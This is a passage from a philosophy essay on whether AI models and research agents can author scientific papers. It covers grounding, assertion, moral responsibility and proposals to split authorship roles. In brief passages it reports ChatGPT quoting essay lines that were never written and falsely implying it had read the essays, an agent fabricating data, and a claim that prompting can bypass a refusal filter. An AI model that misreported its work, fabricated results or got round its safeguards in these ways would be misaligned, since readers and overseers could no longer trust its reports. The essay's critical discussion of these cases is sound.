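To test the argument against scientific work, we need a case in which a model does more than repeat what it has read. Suppose a model finds a new theorem and writes it up in English. It also writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which every definition and step must be exact. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If a step fails, Lean returns an error and the model revises the proof. The paper goes out only when the whole proof passes. OpenAI released Lean code with some of its October 2026 manuscripts.

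The luck argument does not work against this paper. A mathematical truth could not have been false, so the argument has to be that the same method could easily have led to the publication of some other, false statement. The model may well have proposed several false statements along the way, but a false statement has no valid proof, so the kernel would have rejected every attempt and the paper would not have appeared. The quality of the training data does not matter much either, because a model trained on bad mathematics would have failed to produce proofs that the kernel accepted.

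Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, offers a general account of the difference. A model that works from text alone reflects corrections that people made in the past, but new facts cannot affect its output after training. Tools can give the system what Reynolds calls corrective control, the ability to detect and repair a fresh mistake. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" may come from a calibrated instrument whose logs and standards would expose an error, or from a model that produced it because papers of this kind contain such numbers. The sentence has the same meaning and truth conditions in both cases, but only the instrument's reading depends on the sample.

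Even when Lean checks a proof, whether the paper is correct still depends partly on luck. The kernel verifies the formal statement, while readers read the English one. If the model has formalised a slightly weaker theorem, the proof can pass even though the paper is wrong, so somebody has to compare the two statements. Other fields usually have no equivalent of the kernel. An experiment's log can be used to confirm that accuracy dropped, but not that the experiment was a fair test of the hypothesis.

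A conservative might also object that the model does not know the theorem by itself. Reynolds attributes corrective control to the model, tools and reviewers together, so perhaps only the combination knows the theorem. But astronomers know many things only with the help of telescopes, and we still say that the astronomers know them. The model also played a large part in the example, since it found the proof.

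None of this answers the objection about responsibility. Van Woudenberg and colleagues say that even if developers had designed ChatGPT to produce truths, it still could not make assertions, because it could not take responsibility for what it produced. Suppose a reader notices that the formal statement leaves out a case, so the theorem as printed is false. Whoever published the paper has to correct it, and reproaching the model would achieve nothing.

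A checkable proof reduces how much readers must rely on an author who understands the text. Jülich (2026) argues in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* that a chatbot needs a certificate that an auditor can check and the public can contest before it is entitled to answer yes or no when a citizen asks whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. A Lean file comes close to the ideal certificate because anyone can run it. But most scientific findings are more like the corruption case, because they depend on judgments about evidence that no program can settle.

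### Words learned only from words

Conservatives think that authors need to understand what they write, and a model might reliably produce true theorems without understanding any of them. The best-known argument against machine understanding is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers that satisfy Chinese speakers, although he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Critics replied that the man is only part of the system, which might understand as a whole. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and would still not understand Chinese.

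The argument applies to every possible program, whatever its training or tools. The Amsterdam philosophers do not go that far, since they allow that a future AI could be an author. Their argument is closer to a more recent one about systems trained on text.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that cannot see either island taps the cable, learns to predict the replies and eventually impersonates one of the correspondents. As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) recounts, the octopus fails when somebody sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) sets out the distinction between form and meaning on which the story depends. Form is anything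 observable in language, such as marks, bytes or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. A system trained only on form has nothing to learn that relation from, much as nobody could learn a first language from a dictionary, which defines words only with other words.

Bender and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability without understanding their meaning. They added, in a passage that Stone and Stojnić discuss, that people are predisposed to interpret text as someone's coherent message, so readers of a model's output supply the meaning themselves.

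In Van Woudenberg and colleagues' version of the argument, a belief about something requires some relation to it. They name three candidates: a causal link, direct acquaintance through the senses, or the kind of link by which a tree's rings carry information about its age. ChatGPT has no senses, and they find that none of the three relations connects its sentence "some apples are red" to apples.

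The tree-ring example counts against them. The rings carry information about the tree's age because its growth produced them. Sentences about apples carry information about apples because people who had seen apples wrote many of them. If apples had all been blue, people would have written different sentences, and a model trained on them would produce different output. The causal chain from apples to the model's output is longer than the one from a tree's growth to its rings, and it passes through many unreliable writers, but the relation is of the same kind.

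There is also evidence that text carries a good deal of information about the visible world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes experiments with embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents a word or a picture. Researchers took embeddings from a language model and from a vision model trained separately on images. They fitted a simple linear transformation on a small number of matched pairs, and it could then find the right visual concept for words outside those pairs. This would be impossible if text did not preserve much of how visible things resemble and differ from one another. A sceptic can point out that the researchers needed the matched pairs. Text alone seems to teach a model accurately how concepts relate to one another, but not which visible things they refer to.

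Most leading systems now train on images and sound as well as text, and Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think that objections based on confinement to text no longer apply to these systems. But senses may matter less than this suggests. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report an argument that a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. On this view, an internal state represents a fact if training selected that state because it helped to get such facts right. Training a model to be factually accurate could select such states without any images, whereas training it only to predict the next word probably would not.

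Perception also matters more for some subjects than for others. Williams and Bayne observe that understanding "infinity" or "gene" depends mainly on drawing the right inferences, and that blind people can have a partial grasp of "red". The octopus argument is therefore weakest in mathematics, where AI systems have had their greatest successes. It is stronger for a paper on how to dissect a nerve or recognise a rash. Even there, it cannot require every author to have every relevant experience, since a physicist blind from birth can write about optics. How far tools and the ability to act add to a model's understanding is still mostly a matter of theory, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that there is little evidence about it.

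### Borrowed reference

Another reply is that words get their connection to things from the history of their use, not from the speaker's experience. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply externalism, a tradition in the philosophy of language. They describe a student, Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when he reads a single sentence stating that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete in 1931. Luke texts this to a friend. The claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though Luke's one substantial belief about "Peano" is true only of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anybody, because the ants, unlike Luke, did not pick up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

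Experts can fix what a word refers to. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", because her word "beech" refers to whatever tree experts call a beech. When a model is trained on text written by people, its words have the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the model's words can refer even though it has no contact with the world.

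They leave several questions open, including whether a model belongs to a community of speakers and whether it needs at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. They also distinguish the question of whether a model's words refer to Peano from the question of whether the model itself does. Their final example is Izzy, who is isolated from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to write competently through a screen, his only contact with other people. Most people would accept that Izzy can write about Peano. The case supports the claim that isolation doesn't prevent this, but Izzy is a human being, and people may judge him generously because they assume he has a mind.

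Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also think that history fixes what a system's output is about, but they consider existing versions of the theory too closely modelled on people. In their main example, a bank's neural network gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a score of 550. The network's calculations don't explain why that number concerns her creditworthiness. Part of the explanation is the system's history, since its programmers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored.

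Borrowing explains how a model can use words that already exist, but papers often introduce new ones. An agent that discovered an unknown family of proteins would have to name it, and there would be no earlier speaker to borrow the name from. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. According to Millière and Buckner, Lederman and Mahowald's solution is to credit the model with beliefs and intentions if this is the most tractable way to explain its behaviour. This reopens the dispute about whether models have intentions.

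The larger difficulty is that people can refer to things they know little about. Luke refers to Peano, but he could not write a paper about him. The externalist replies defeat the claim that a model's words are about nothing, but the Amsterdam philosophers already accept that generated texts are about things. An author needs to see why a result holds, to tell what would change if an assumption failed, and to answer a referee who has misread the argument. Whether models can do this is an empirical question, and a later section reports the relevant experiments.

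One liberal reply is that models have full understanding. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that sophisticated language models have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. As Millière and Buckner explain, the argument starts from the fact that people reliably and literally describe models as answering questions. Only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so evidence that models answer questions is also evidence that they have beliefs and intentions. A conservative will doubt that the description is literal and point again to the automatic door that "knew" someone was there. Cappelen and Dever can fairly answer that crediting the door with knowledge lets us predict only that it will open, while crediting a model with a belief about a proof lets us predict its replies to many further questions. How often those predictions succeed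 is again an empirical question.

### Whether a machine can assert

Even a system that understood its own sentences might not be able to assert them. Several writers look to the people behind the machine for what else a speaker needs, and Williams and Bayne survey their proposals. In 2013 Philip Nickel compared a talking machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy a bag of flour. The girl speaks, but her father is responsible for the request. In 2022 Mitchell Green and Jan Michel described a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. The department endorses everything the system outputs, so the system's words count as the department's.

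Nobody fills the father's role in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, because no person has decided what the chatbot will say. Scientific papers fit the comparison better, because somebody submits them and a laboratory could announce in advance that it stands behind whatever its agent publishes. But the comparison still fits research agents badly. *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn 2025) considers how AI systems might speak on a person's behalf. If a human proxy reads out a script, the claim belongs entirely to whoever wrote it. A proxy with some freedom, such as a spokesperson, can make claims about what her employer thinks. When an agent reports an unexpected result, nobody has written a script and nobody yet has a view about the result. The researcher makes the claim only once she has read the paper and adopted it, which amounts to appropriation.

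*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* questions whether pointing to a chatbot's owner is enough, because the commitments people make in speech hold between the particular speakers.

Butlin and Viebahn set two requirements for a machine to make assertions of its own. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text does not meet the first requirement, since its function is to produce likely sentences, but a model trained further for correctness may meet it. The second requirement is harder to meet, because others must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People do keep track of which models make things up, and developers adjust models in response to people's ratings, so Butlin and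 Viebahn allow that some models may meet the tracking and sensitivity conditions. They show that these are not enough with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The complaints do not punish it, because nothing can be bad for a thermometer. They suggest that a system would have to be conscious, or to care about something, before a loss of credibility could harm it.

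Williams and Bayne conclude from the same mixed evidence that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day is not fully asserting that she went to the zoo, but she is doing more than making a noise. They call this proto-assertion and think that chatbots do something similar. Unlike a thermometer, chatbots explain and defend their output, mostly avoid contradicting it and withdraw it when corrected.

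In early 2025, generative AI systems were inconsistent at withdrawing false claims. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays. ChatGPT praised them and quoted lines she had never written. When she objected, it admitted that it had not read one of the essays but falsely implied that it had read others. This was a poor retraction, though newer models may do better.

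Proto-assertion is a plausible description of what chatbots do, and it undermines the assumption that a system either asserts fully or not at all. But it does not qualify a model for authorship, just as it would not qualify a toddler, because readers of a paper expect an author who can fully stand behind the results.

Some philosophers think readers can do without assertion. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that talking to a chatbot is a game of make-believe in which its words are literally meaningless, but that people can learn from it as they do from a scientific instrument. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers a less drastic idea, quasi-assertion. A sentence may give a reader knowledge simply because a reliable state of information caused it, regardless of any prior beliefs or intentions. The paper still denies that models assert, because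 people do not owe them the respect that belongs to cooperative speech. If quasi-assertion is enough for knowledge, readers can learn as much from a generated paper as from any other, and lack only a person who has vouched for its correctness.

### Access to the reasons

Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, holds that responsible authorship requires "authorial warrant", the capacity to understand, justify and defend the claims in one's own contribution. Someone can sign a paper and accept blame for it without knowing why its conclusions should be true, but Mirończuk considers that responsibility merely nominal. It becomes substantive only if the person can access the reasons a claim depends on. The practical test is whether she can reconstruct the reasoning without appealing to the fact that a model produced it.

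One objection is that hardly anyone in a large collaboration could meet this standard. The philosopher Neil Levy has argued that often nobody can answer for the whole paper, so it is unfair to exclude AI systems for the same failing. Mirończuk replies that authors need warrant only for their own contributions, so a statistician must be able to defend the statistics but not the chemistry. Most of the physicists on the Higgs boson paper would then qualify as authors, at least for the parts they worked on.

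He denies that a generative model can have even local warrant, because it cannot understand, justify or defend a claim and is not the kind of agent that can bear responsibility. His claim about understanding needs more support than he gives it. A model that has found a proof can often explain each step on request, perhaps better than the person who submitted the paper, and only someone who already accepts the arguments about grounding will dismiss the explanation as empty. His claim about responsibility does not depend on how well the model explains the proof.

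Mirończuk's standard is demanding for people too. He distinguishes routine delegation, such as correcting grammar, from cognitive delegation, in which a model's output becomes the basis for deciding what to claim. Asking a model for possible references is routine if the researcher assesses each one herself, but letting it decide which ones matter is cognitive. He permits cognitive delegation even when the researcher could not have produced the result from scratch, but she must evaluate it by suitable means and be able to defend it. Signing a text may not guarantee even basic familiarity with it. In a small study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, which he cites with caution, people who had just written an essay with a model were less able to quote from it than people who had written theirs without one.

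Suppose a mathematician submits the model's theorem under her own name. She has compared the formal statement with the English one and checked the proof in Lean, but she cannot follow the argument. She can defend the claim that the theorem is true, but if a referee asks why it is true, or whether the method would work for a related problem, she can only repeat the model's explanation. By Mirończuk's test, she lacks warrant for the argument in her paper. A supervisor who signs an agent's interpretation of data he has never examined likewise lacks warrant for that interpretation.

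## The argument that an author must answer for what is written

An AI research agent could meet the conservatives' requirements for intention and knowledge and still be unable to answer for its paper. Journals usually give this inability as their reason for refusing to list AI systems as authors, and the argument does not depend on any theory of meaning.

Answering for a paper can mean explaining and justifying it when asked (answerability) or being open to blame, sanction or a duty to correct it when it is wrong (accountability). Someone can be answerable without being accountable. For example, a company's press officer may have to explain a faulty product that she had no part in making. Writers on AI authorship often use either word for both, which causes some of their disagreements.

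### Moral agency

In October 2026 Resnik and colleagues restated the case against AI authors with research agents in mind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An author must be able to bear moral responsibility for the paper.
2. Only a moral agent can bear moral responsibility.
3. A moral agent understands its duties and has an internal motivation to act on them.
4. Present AI research agents have no such understanding or motivation.

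It follows that present research agents cannot be authors, however much of the work they do.

To separate causing something from being morally responsible for it, they imagine a three-year-old who breaks a pottery plate in a gift shop. The child is a causal agent because she broke the plate, but we do not blame her, because she cannot yet make decisions based on moral principles. We might blame her parent, who is a moral agent, had a duty to watch her and contributed to the accident by not doing so. An AI agent that invents a data point is like the child, and a scientist who left it unsupervised is like the parent.

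The example shows that causing a result is not enough for moral responsibility. But it gives no reason to call the scientist an author, since the parent may be to blame for the broken plate without having broken it. It also does not cover cases where supervision was good. If a parent watches carefully and the child still breaks a plate, the parent is hardly to blame but may still have to pay for it. Similarly, if a careful scientist's agent makes an error she could not reasonably have caught, she has done nothing wrong but still has to correct the paper.

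Resnik and colleagues think that moral understanding and motivation require a body, consciousness, self-awareness, metacognition, a personal history, and emotions such as compassion, shame and guilt. They conclude that present systems lack moral understanding and motivation because of a lack of evidence that these systems have such properties. They admit that the question is controversial and that some philosophers require less for moral agency. They also allow that future systems might qualify, but say that this is no reason to treat present ones as moral agents, just as the fact that an eight-year-old will be an adult in ten years is no reason to let her vote now.

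Their definition of a moral agent may be too demanding for its purpose. Suppose a chemist keeps honest records only because he is afraid of getting caught. He understands his duty but has no internal motivation to do it, at least in this part of his life. Journals can still deal with him, because a retraction or the loss of a grant would hurt him. For authorship, sensitivity to sanctions seems to matter more than doing one's duty for its own sake. This doesn't help the liberals much, since on Butlin and Viebahn's account a loss of credibility is not bad for a system unless the system is conscious or cares about something. The argument can therefore drop its most contestable premise and still reach the same conclusion about present systems.

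### Consent

An author must also agree to publication. Resnik and colleagues hold that only an autonomous moral agent who can make informed choices based on their own values can give valid consent. According to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computer science, similarly requires all authors to know that the work is being published and to take equal responsibility for it.

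The writer of the newsletter Sentient Syllabus invited ChatGPT to co-author a work, and it replied that as an AI it could not co-author a scientific manuscript. He attributed this reply to a filter that ChatGPT's developers had built in, which he said deliberate prompting could easily bypass. He also argued that a willing contribution already implies consent.

He is probably right that the refusal reveals little about what ChatGPT wants. But an acceptance would reveal no more, since developers could have trained the model to accept. Among people, too, contributing to a paper does not imply consent to be its author. A technician who willingly runs an assay has not agreed to put her name to the conclusions somebody else draws from it.

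The consent requirement adds less to the case against AI authors than it seems to. Consent protects people from association with claims they reject and from duties they never took on. If a model has no values or interests, putting its name on a paper does not wrong it, and the missing consent is only another sign that there is nobody to ask. Readers do lose some assurance, because a listed author has normally read and approved the final version. An AI agent could provide part of that assurance by checking the final text against its own logs and reporting any discrepancies.

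### Levy's objection

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an influential adviser to journals, says that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the submitted work. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, takes responsibility here to mean answerability and agrees that AI systems lack it. But he denies that authors need it, because a specialist in data analysis may be listed as an author on a medical paper with little understanding of the hypothesis it tests.

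Levy argues that in what philosophers of science call radically collaborative research, often nobody can answer for the whole paper, not even the lead author. No one person understands both the overall contribution and the workings of every part, or can verify that everyone collected and analysed the data properly. Some fields also rely on computer models that have grown over many years in ways that nobody can now reconstruct. In a multi-country trial, the expert at one site may be indispensable there but have nothing useful to add about the rest. If authors must be able to answer for the whole paper, many human authors do not qualify, and neither do AI systems.

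ICMJE's fourth criterion could be read as requiring less, only that authors ensure questions about the work are properly investigated. Levy thinks this would be too easy to satisfy, because a research coordinator who took no part in the study could do it. But ICMJE requires authors to meet all four criteria, and the other three already exclude such a coordinator. This reading is therefore reasonable, though the criterion is still hard for an AI system to meet. An agent with complete logs might trace an error better than most people could, but it cannot promise to be available in five years, because its developer may have retired it by then.

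Levy sets out three options:

1. Journals could drop accountability and grant authorship to anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution. In that case, he says, we may have to acknowledge that AI systems can be authors and already should be.
2. Journals could enforce accountability for the whole paper. This would exclude AI systems and many people who now count as authors, who might receive a lesser status that he calls "authorship-lite". Many of the most important papers would have no authors at all.
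3. Journals could require authors to be accountable only for their own contributions. Nearly everyone who is now an author would remain one, but AI systems would not qualify, because they cannot take responsibility even for their own part.

AI systems could qualify as authors only if the accountability requirement were dropped. Levy describes local accountability as the least disruptive option, but it still requires authors to be responsible, so his argument does not fully support his paper's title. He makes a strong case against requiring every author to answer for everything, but gives no independent argument that a contribution should be enough for authorship.

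One of Levy's critics, Gert Helgesson, had already accepted much of this. In *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers*, Helgesson and Eriksson (2017) argued that when a paper turns out to be fraudulent, it is unreasonable to hold every author morally responsible for all of it, or to assume that one particular author always is. According to The Ethics Blog (2018), they also found three possible interpretations of ICMJE's criterion. Helgesson and William Bülow later replied to Levy that the criterion plainly means local responsibility, according to Pär Segerdahl's summary of the exchange on The Ethics Blog. On their reading, authors answer for the parts they have the competence to judge, and if they suspect something wrong elsewhere in the paper, they must raise it and help to get it investigated. This fits ICMJE's phrase "all aspects of the work" better than it might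 seem to, because the duty to help with an investigation covers the whole paper even though the duty to explain does not.

Segerdahl also doubts that ChatGPT makes intellectual contributions, because a contributor must be able to assess her own ideas critically and defend or abandon them. If he is right, AI systems would not be authors even under the most permissive of Levy's options. The objection may have been fair to the chatbots of 2024, but it is harder to sustain against an agent that abandons its hypothesis when an experiment contradicts it, or rewrites a proof after Lean rejects a step.

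### Whether the reply to Levy succeeds

Resnik and colleagues discuss Levy's conclusion as an objection to their view. They accept that authorship standards should take account of technology, but think journals should still require responsibility. If nobody can reproduce the data, or somebody suspects that an image is fabricated, someone must be responsible. Flawed data can also harm patients, for instance when regulators approve a drug based on them. Resnik and colleagues compare research agents to a car's fuel pump. A mechanic may say that a faulty pump is responsible for the car's poor acceleration, but people repair or replace the pump rather than blame it. Papers should therefore list research agents among the tools used, so that readers can judge how much to trust the work that depended on them.

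This does not answer Levy's point. He can agree that somebody must deal with irreproducible data, but he claims that many accepted authors could not do so. Resnik and colleagues do not discuss radically collaborative research in their reply. Their reasons support requiring at least one answerable author on each paper, but do not show that every author must be answerable. A paper that listed a model alongside a scientist who vouched for the whole paper would be consistent with those reasons.

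They might respond that a widespread practice can still be wrong, as they say elsewhere about ghost and honorary authorship. LERU, an association of European research universities, treats unjustified authorship as a persistent fault that needs a change of culture in *Responsible and equitable authorship must become the new normal*. But hardly anyone thinks the specialists Levy describes are doing something wrong.

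A better reply is that authors are responsible for their own contributions, as Helgesson and Bülow say. Specialists could then remain authors, and the argument about moral agency would still exclude the model. Resnik and colleagues would have some difficulty adopting this reply for papers written with AI agents, because there they want one person to answer for everything. They hold that if an agent fabricates data, the scientist who used it should bear moral responsibility and might face a finding of misconduct. They acknowledge that we do not usually treat principal investigators this harshly when a student misbehaves, but argue that otherwise nobody would be responsible. They add that US federal rules count reckless conduct as misconduct, and that publishing an AI system's output without reviewing it is reckless.

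They also concede that when an agent acts autonomously, the researcher may not know every decision behind a claim. A scientist working alone with a capable agent is then in much the same position as the lead author of a radically collaborative paper, responsible for work she cannot fully check. The scientist is worse off in one respect, because the lead author can pass a question to a colleague who is responsible for the answer.

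### Authors who have died, and groups

A further objection to the requirement is that many uncontroversial authors, such as deceased ones, cannot take responsibility either. Miller's *Holding Large Language Models to Account* attributes this argument to the philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Patrick Lin, who criticised *Nature*'s ban on AI authors in the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *AI-Assisted Authorship* (January 2023). They proposed considering instead how much of the AI system's contribution survives in the final product and whether such work would normally earn a human author credit.

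Suppose a biologist designs an experiment, collects the data and drafts most of the paper, then dies before her colleagues finish it. Hardly anyone would object if they listed her as an author. On a strict reading of ICMJE's criteria she does not qualify, because she cannot explain the data or correct a mistake, and she never approved the final version. But she is morally responsible for her work. If she faked her results, she deserves the blame, even though she will never receive it. Resnik and colleagues can accept her as an author because she was a moral agent when she did the work.

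But accepting her weakens their practical argument. They want responsible authors so that somebody can deal with problems after publication, and in this case only her surviving colleagues can do that. If having such colleagues is enough for a dead co-author, it would seem to be enough for a model. The remaining difference is that the biologist deserves credit for good work and blame for bad, while it is doubtful that a model deserves either. This is a reason to treat them differently, but it has little to do with protecting the scientific record.

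When the only author of a paper has died, nobody can answer for it, and readers have to rely on the text, the data and other people's attempts to reproduce the work. This is manageable because it is rare. It might be less manageable if AI agents submitted thousands of papers with no human answerable for them.

Groups raise a different difficulty. Miller gives the example of the Meta Fundamental AI Research Diplomacy Team, which has no legal personality but which *Science* accepted as the author of a paper on a system that plays the board game Diplomacy. A team as such also has no body, conscience or capacity for shame, and can be an author only because its members have these things and can reply to letters. US law treats corporations similarly. Resnik and colleagues point out that corporations have had legal rights for more than 130 years but still cannot be inventors under patent law, and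 count as authors of copyrighted works only by contracting with the people who create them.

Group authorship therefore mostly supports the conservatives, though it suggests a compromise. If a paper's authors are responsible for it collectively, as some writers Miller cites maintain, then one human co-author may be enough to answer for the whole team. A laboratory could publish under a collective name that covers both its staff and its AI agents. This would leave open the original question of whether the agents are members of the group or part of its equipment.

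*Scientific Muse and Misuse*, a law article, rejects AI systems as authors but considers naming the companies and developers behind them as co-authors, who would then be liable for misconduct. This would work for OpenAI's mathematical papers, since the company gave its model the problems, but not for a paper by a hospital researcher who subscribes to a commercial agent, because the company selling the agent would not know about the paper and could not approve it.

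### Responsibility as learning from mistakes

Miller argues that any model capable of contributing to science can also take responsibility for its contribution. A language model contributes words. If it were not really using language, those words would belong to the people who prompted it, and it would have contributed nothing. So a model that contributes is a language user. Miller then relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that using a language means following public rules, and that where there are rules, it must be possible to get them systematically wrong. Models do get things wrong in this way when they make up facts. Developers can use these errors in further training, so a model can always, in principle, learn from its mistakes, and Miller thinks responsibility in science amounts to no more than this.

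Miller defends this thin notion of responsibility by pointing to human authors. Universities rarely enforce sanctions for misconduct, some countries hardly punish it, and some heads of large laboratories may not care whether their papers are right. The dead cannot learn from their errors, yet they remain authors. If these people meet the requirement, he says, the requirement can be no more than the possibility of improving after failure.

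The comparison with human authors does not establish this. A fraudster who escapes punishment still deserves it, so lax enforcement does not show that responsibility has nothing to do with blame. The thin notion is also too broad. The imaginary thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints improves in response to failure, but nobody would call it responsible for its readings.

It is also unclear whether the system that made an error is the one that learns from it. Developers who retrain a model on its errors may release the result as a new version and leave the old one unchanged. Resnik and colleagues raise this problem in another context, noting that updates and further training keep changing these systems, which makes it hard to say when one is still the same system. A scientist who learns from an error is the person who made it, and she can also correct the paper, whereas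 retraining only affects what the model writes next.

A record of a system's errors is still useful. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each research agent a unique identifier, like researchers' ORCID numbers, so that others could check whether papers produced with its help tend to share a particular bias or error. They compare the identifier to the serial number on an electron microscope and say that it would not make the agent an author. An identifier would also do most of what Miller's kind of responsibility could do for readers.

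### Papers with no eligible author

Resnik and colleagues open with a scene from the near future. A scientist checks on a project she assigned to her chief research agent two weeks earlier. The agent has planned the work, directed other agents and robots, hired a few people for tasks the robots could not do, analysed the data and drafted a paper. She makes some revisions, approves the paper and tells the agent to submit it.

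If she made only minor revisions, the paper may have no eligible author under ICMJE's criteria. The same problem arose with The AI Scientist's workshop papers.

Resnik and colleagues respond by calling for more human work. People should take part at the important decision points and supervise the agent as if it were a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. If a project has gone ahead without them, someone could still audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce an experiment, though Resnik and colleagues consider such late additions less than ideal. They also reject the suggestion that an uncredited agent is a ghost author, arguing that this presumes agents have the rights and responsibilities of people.

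More supervision would probably make papers more reliable, which is a good reason for it regardless of who counts as an author. But requiring it in future projects doesn't settle how to label a sound result that an agent has already produced. Auditing data and checking arguments is also roughly what a good referee does, and referees are not listed as authors. Even if an agent has no right to credit, readers can still be misled about who did the research. Resnik and colleagues rely on disclosing the agent's part in the methods section to prevent this.

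*Authorship without writing*, by Clint Hurshman and three colleagues, offers a second answer, based on a comparison between two professors. Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, the basic idea for a thesis, a rough structure and some citations. Charlie writes a draft, Smith criticises it, Charlie revises it, and Smith checks the argument and the references and signs as senior author. Jones does exactly the same, except that her "Charlie" is a language model. The argument is then short:

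- Smith is an author.
- If Smith is an author, then so is Jones.
- Therefore Jones is an author.

Smith meets all four ICMJE criteria without writing any of the text, and Jones's contribution is the same. Requiring authors to write some of the text would exclude thousands of the more than 15,000 co-authors of a 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccination. Hurshman and colleagues accept that Smith trains a young researcher while Jones does not, and that this is a reason for universities to discourage what Jones does, but they deny that it makes her less of an author. They think that Jones has to check her draft more thoroughly than Smith does, because she cannot trust the model as Smith trusts a competent postdoc and nobody else can take responsibility for the model's part. If she does, her contribution may be more authorial than Smith's.

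The analogy is convincing for Jones, who supplied the thesis and the structure, but not for the scientist who gave the research agent a topic and let it work out the rest. A professor who gave a postdoc only a topic and later approved the paper would come close to honorary authorship, and replacing the postdoc with a machine does not strengthen her claim to authorship. As agents get better at choosing hypotheses, the analogy will cover fewer of their papers.

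Leaving the model off the byline also leaves an awkward gap at the front. Smith is listed last, after Charlie, while Jones, who did the same amount of work, is listed as the only author and so looks more productive. Hurshman and colleagues see this as a pragmatic reason to list the model where a human collaborator would go. They grant that models lack the inner features of an author, such as intentions, but say that Jones's model plays the role of a co-author in the project. One of them, Earp, explores the idea of a model as something like a "junior author" in *Doing ethics with AI* (2025). Their reason for listing the model is to represent Jones's work accurately, and a statement of who did what could also do this, provided that the people who read her CV also read the statement.

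Another possibility is to accept that some papers have no author. *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* defends a similar view about copyright. It treats authorship as a status for those who can bear responsibility and concludes that some AI-generated works have no author. Among other things, it suggests putting some of these works in the public domain. Science could likewise tolerate a gap in credit, but somebody would still have to handle corrections.

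Splitting authorship into separate roles would deal with both credit and corrections. Earp, Guernon and Porsdam Mann proposed this in a 2026 preprint, *Authorship schmauthorship*. In a BMJ commentary on the preprint, the philosopher and journal editor Udo Schuklenk says that they give good reasons to think generative AI will force such a split, and that different kinds of output may need different criteria. Habgood-Coote's scheme of contributors, writers, spokespeople and guarantors shows how the split could work. In the scene with the research agent, the agent would be the main contributor and writer, and the scientist could be spokesperson and guarantor. The argument from responsibility would then bar AI systems only from speaking for the paper or guaranteeing it.

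Others have proposed milder versions. The sociologist Robert Braun, according to the IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*, would keep a list of human contributions and specify where AI shaped each of them. Ryan (2026), in *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output*, suggests a new type of article, the "Research-Discovery Report". He argues that a scholar who submits AI-generated research as her own makes a false or very misleading claim, even if she discloses the source, but that she can truthfully call herself the author of a report on what the system found. She would submit her prompts and records with the report. *Owning what one did not make* makes the general point that the same contribution may give a person no claim to be the sole creator of a work but a good claim to be its editor.

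These proposals depend on the guarantor. Schuklenk thinks a journal needs nothing more, so he considers papers without authors a pseudo-problem. He says that reviewers in blind review already judge papers without knowing who wrote them, and that universities and funders can work out who deserves credit. Yet he also reports that some people now send his journal two or three full-length manuscripts a week, on a wide range of topics. They are unlikely to check each one properly, and a guarantee is only as reliable as the checking behind it. Ryan's proposal has a similar weakness, since it asks scholars to check the parts that are easy to check, such as references, and serious errors often lie elsewhere. Kozminski University's *Who is responsible for knowledge created with AI?* reports a stricter standard from the management scholar Anna Morgan-Thomas, who says that researchers should not put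 their names to a conclusion if they cannot explain where it came from or revise it under scrutiny.

Splitting authorship with a guarantor of that kind describes the research agent's paper more accurately than the other answers do, because it identifies who did the work and who will answer for it without treating them as the same. It creates a problem for institutions that now count papers, since someone who guarantees forty agent-written papers a year will look extraordinarily productive until hiring committees learn to tell a guarantor from a contributor. That may take a while, as *Who Gets Credit for a Scientific Paper?* (2026) reports that 42 percent of top institutions already lack clear rules on authorship.

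## Tests of whether models plan and understand

Conservatives hold that a model neither intends nor understands what it writes. Both claims are partly philosophical, but they also suggest predictions about models. A system that has no intentions should not plan the end of a sentence before starting it, and a system that has no understanding should be poor at telling evidence for a hypothesis from evidence against it. Researchers have tested such predictions by looking inside a model's network and by watching agents do research.

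### Choosing the rhyme before the line

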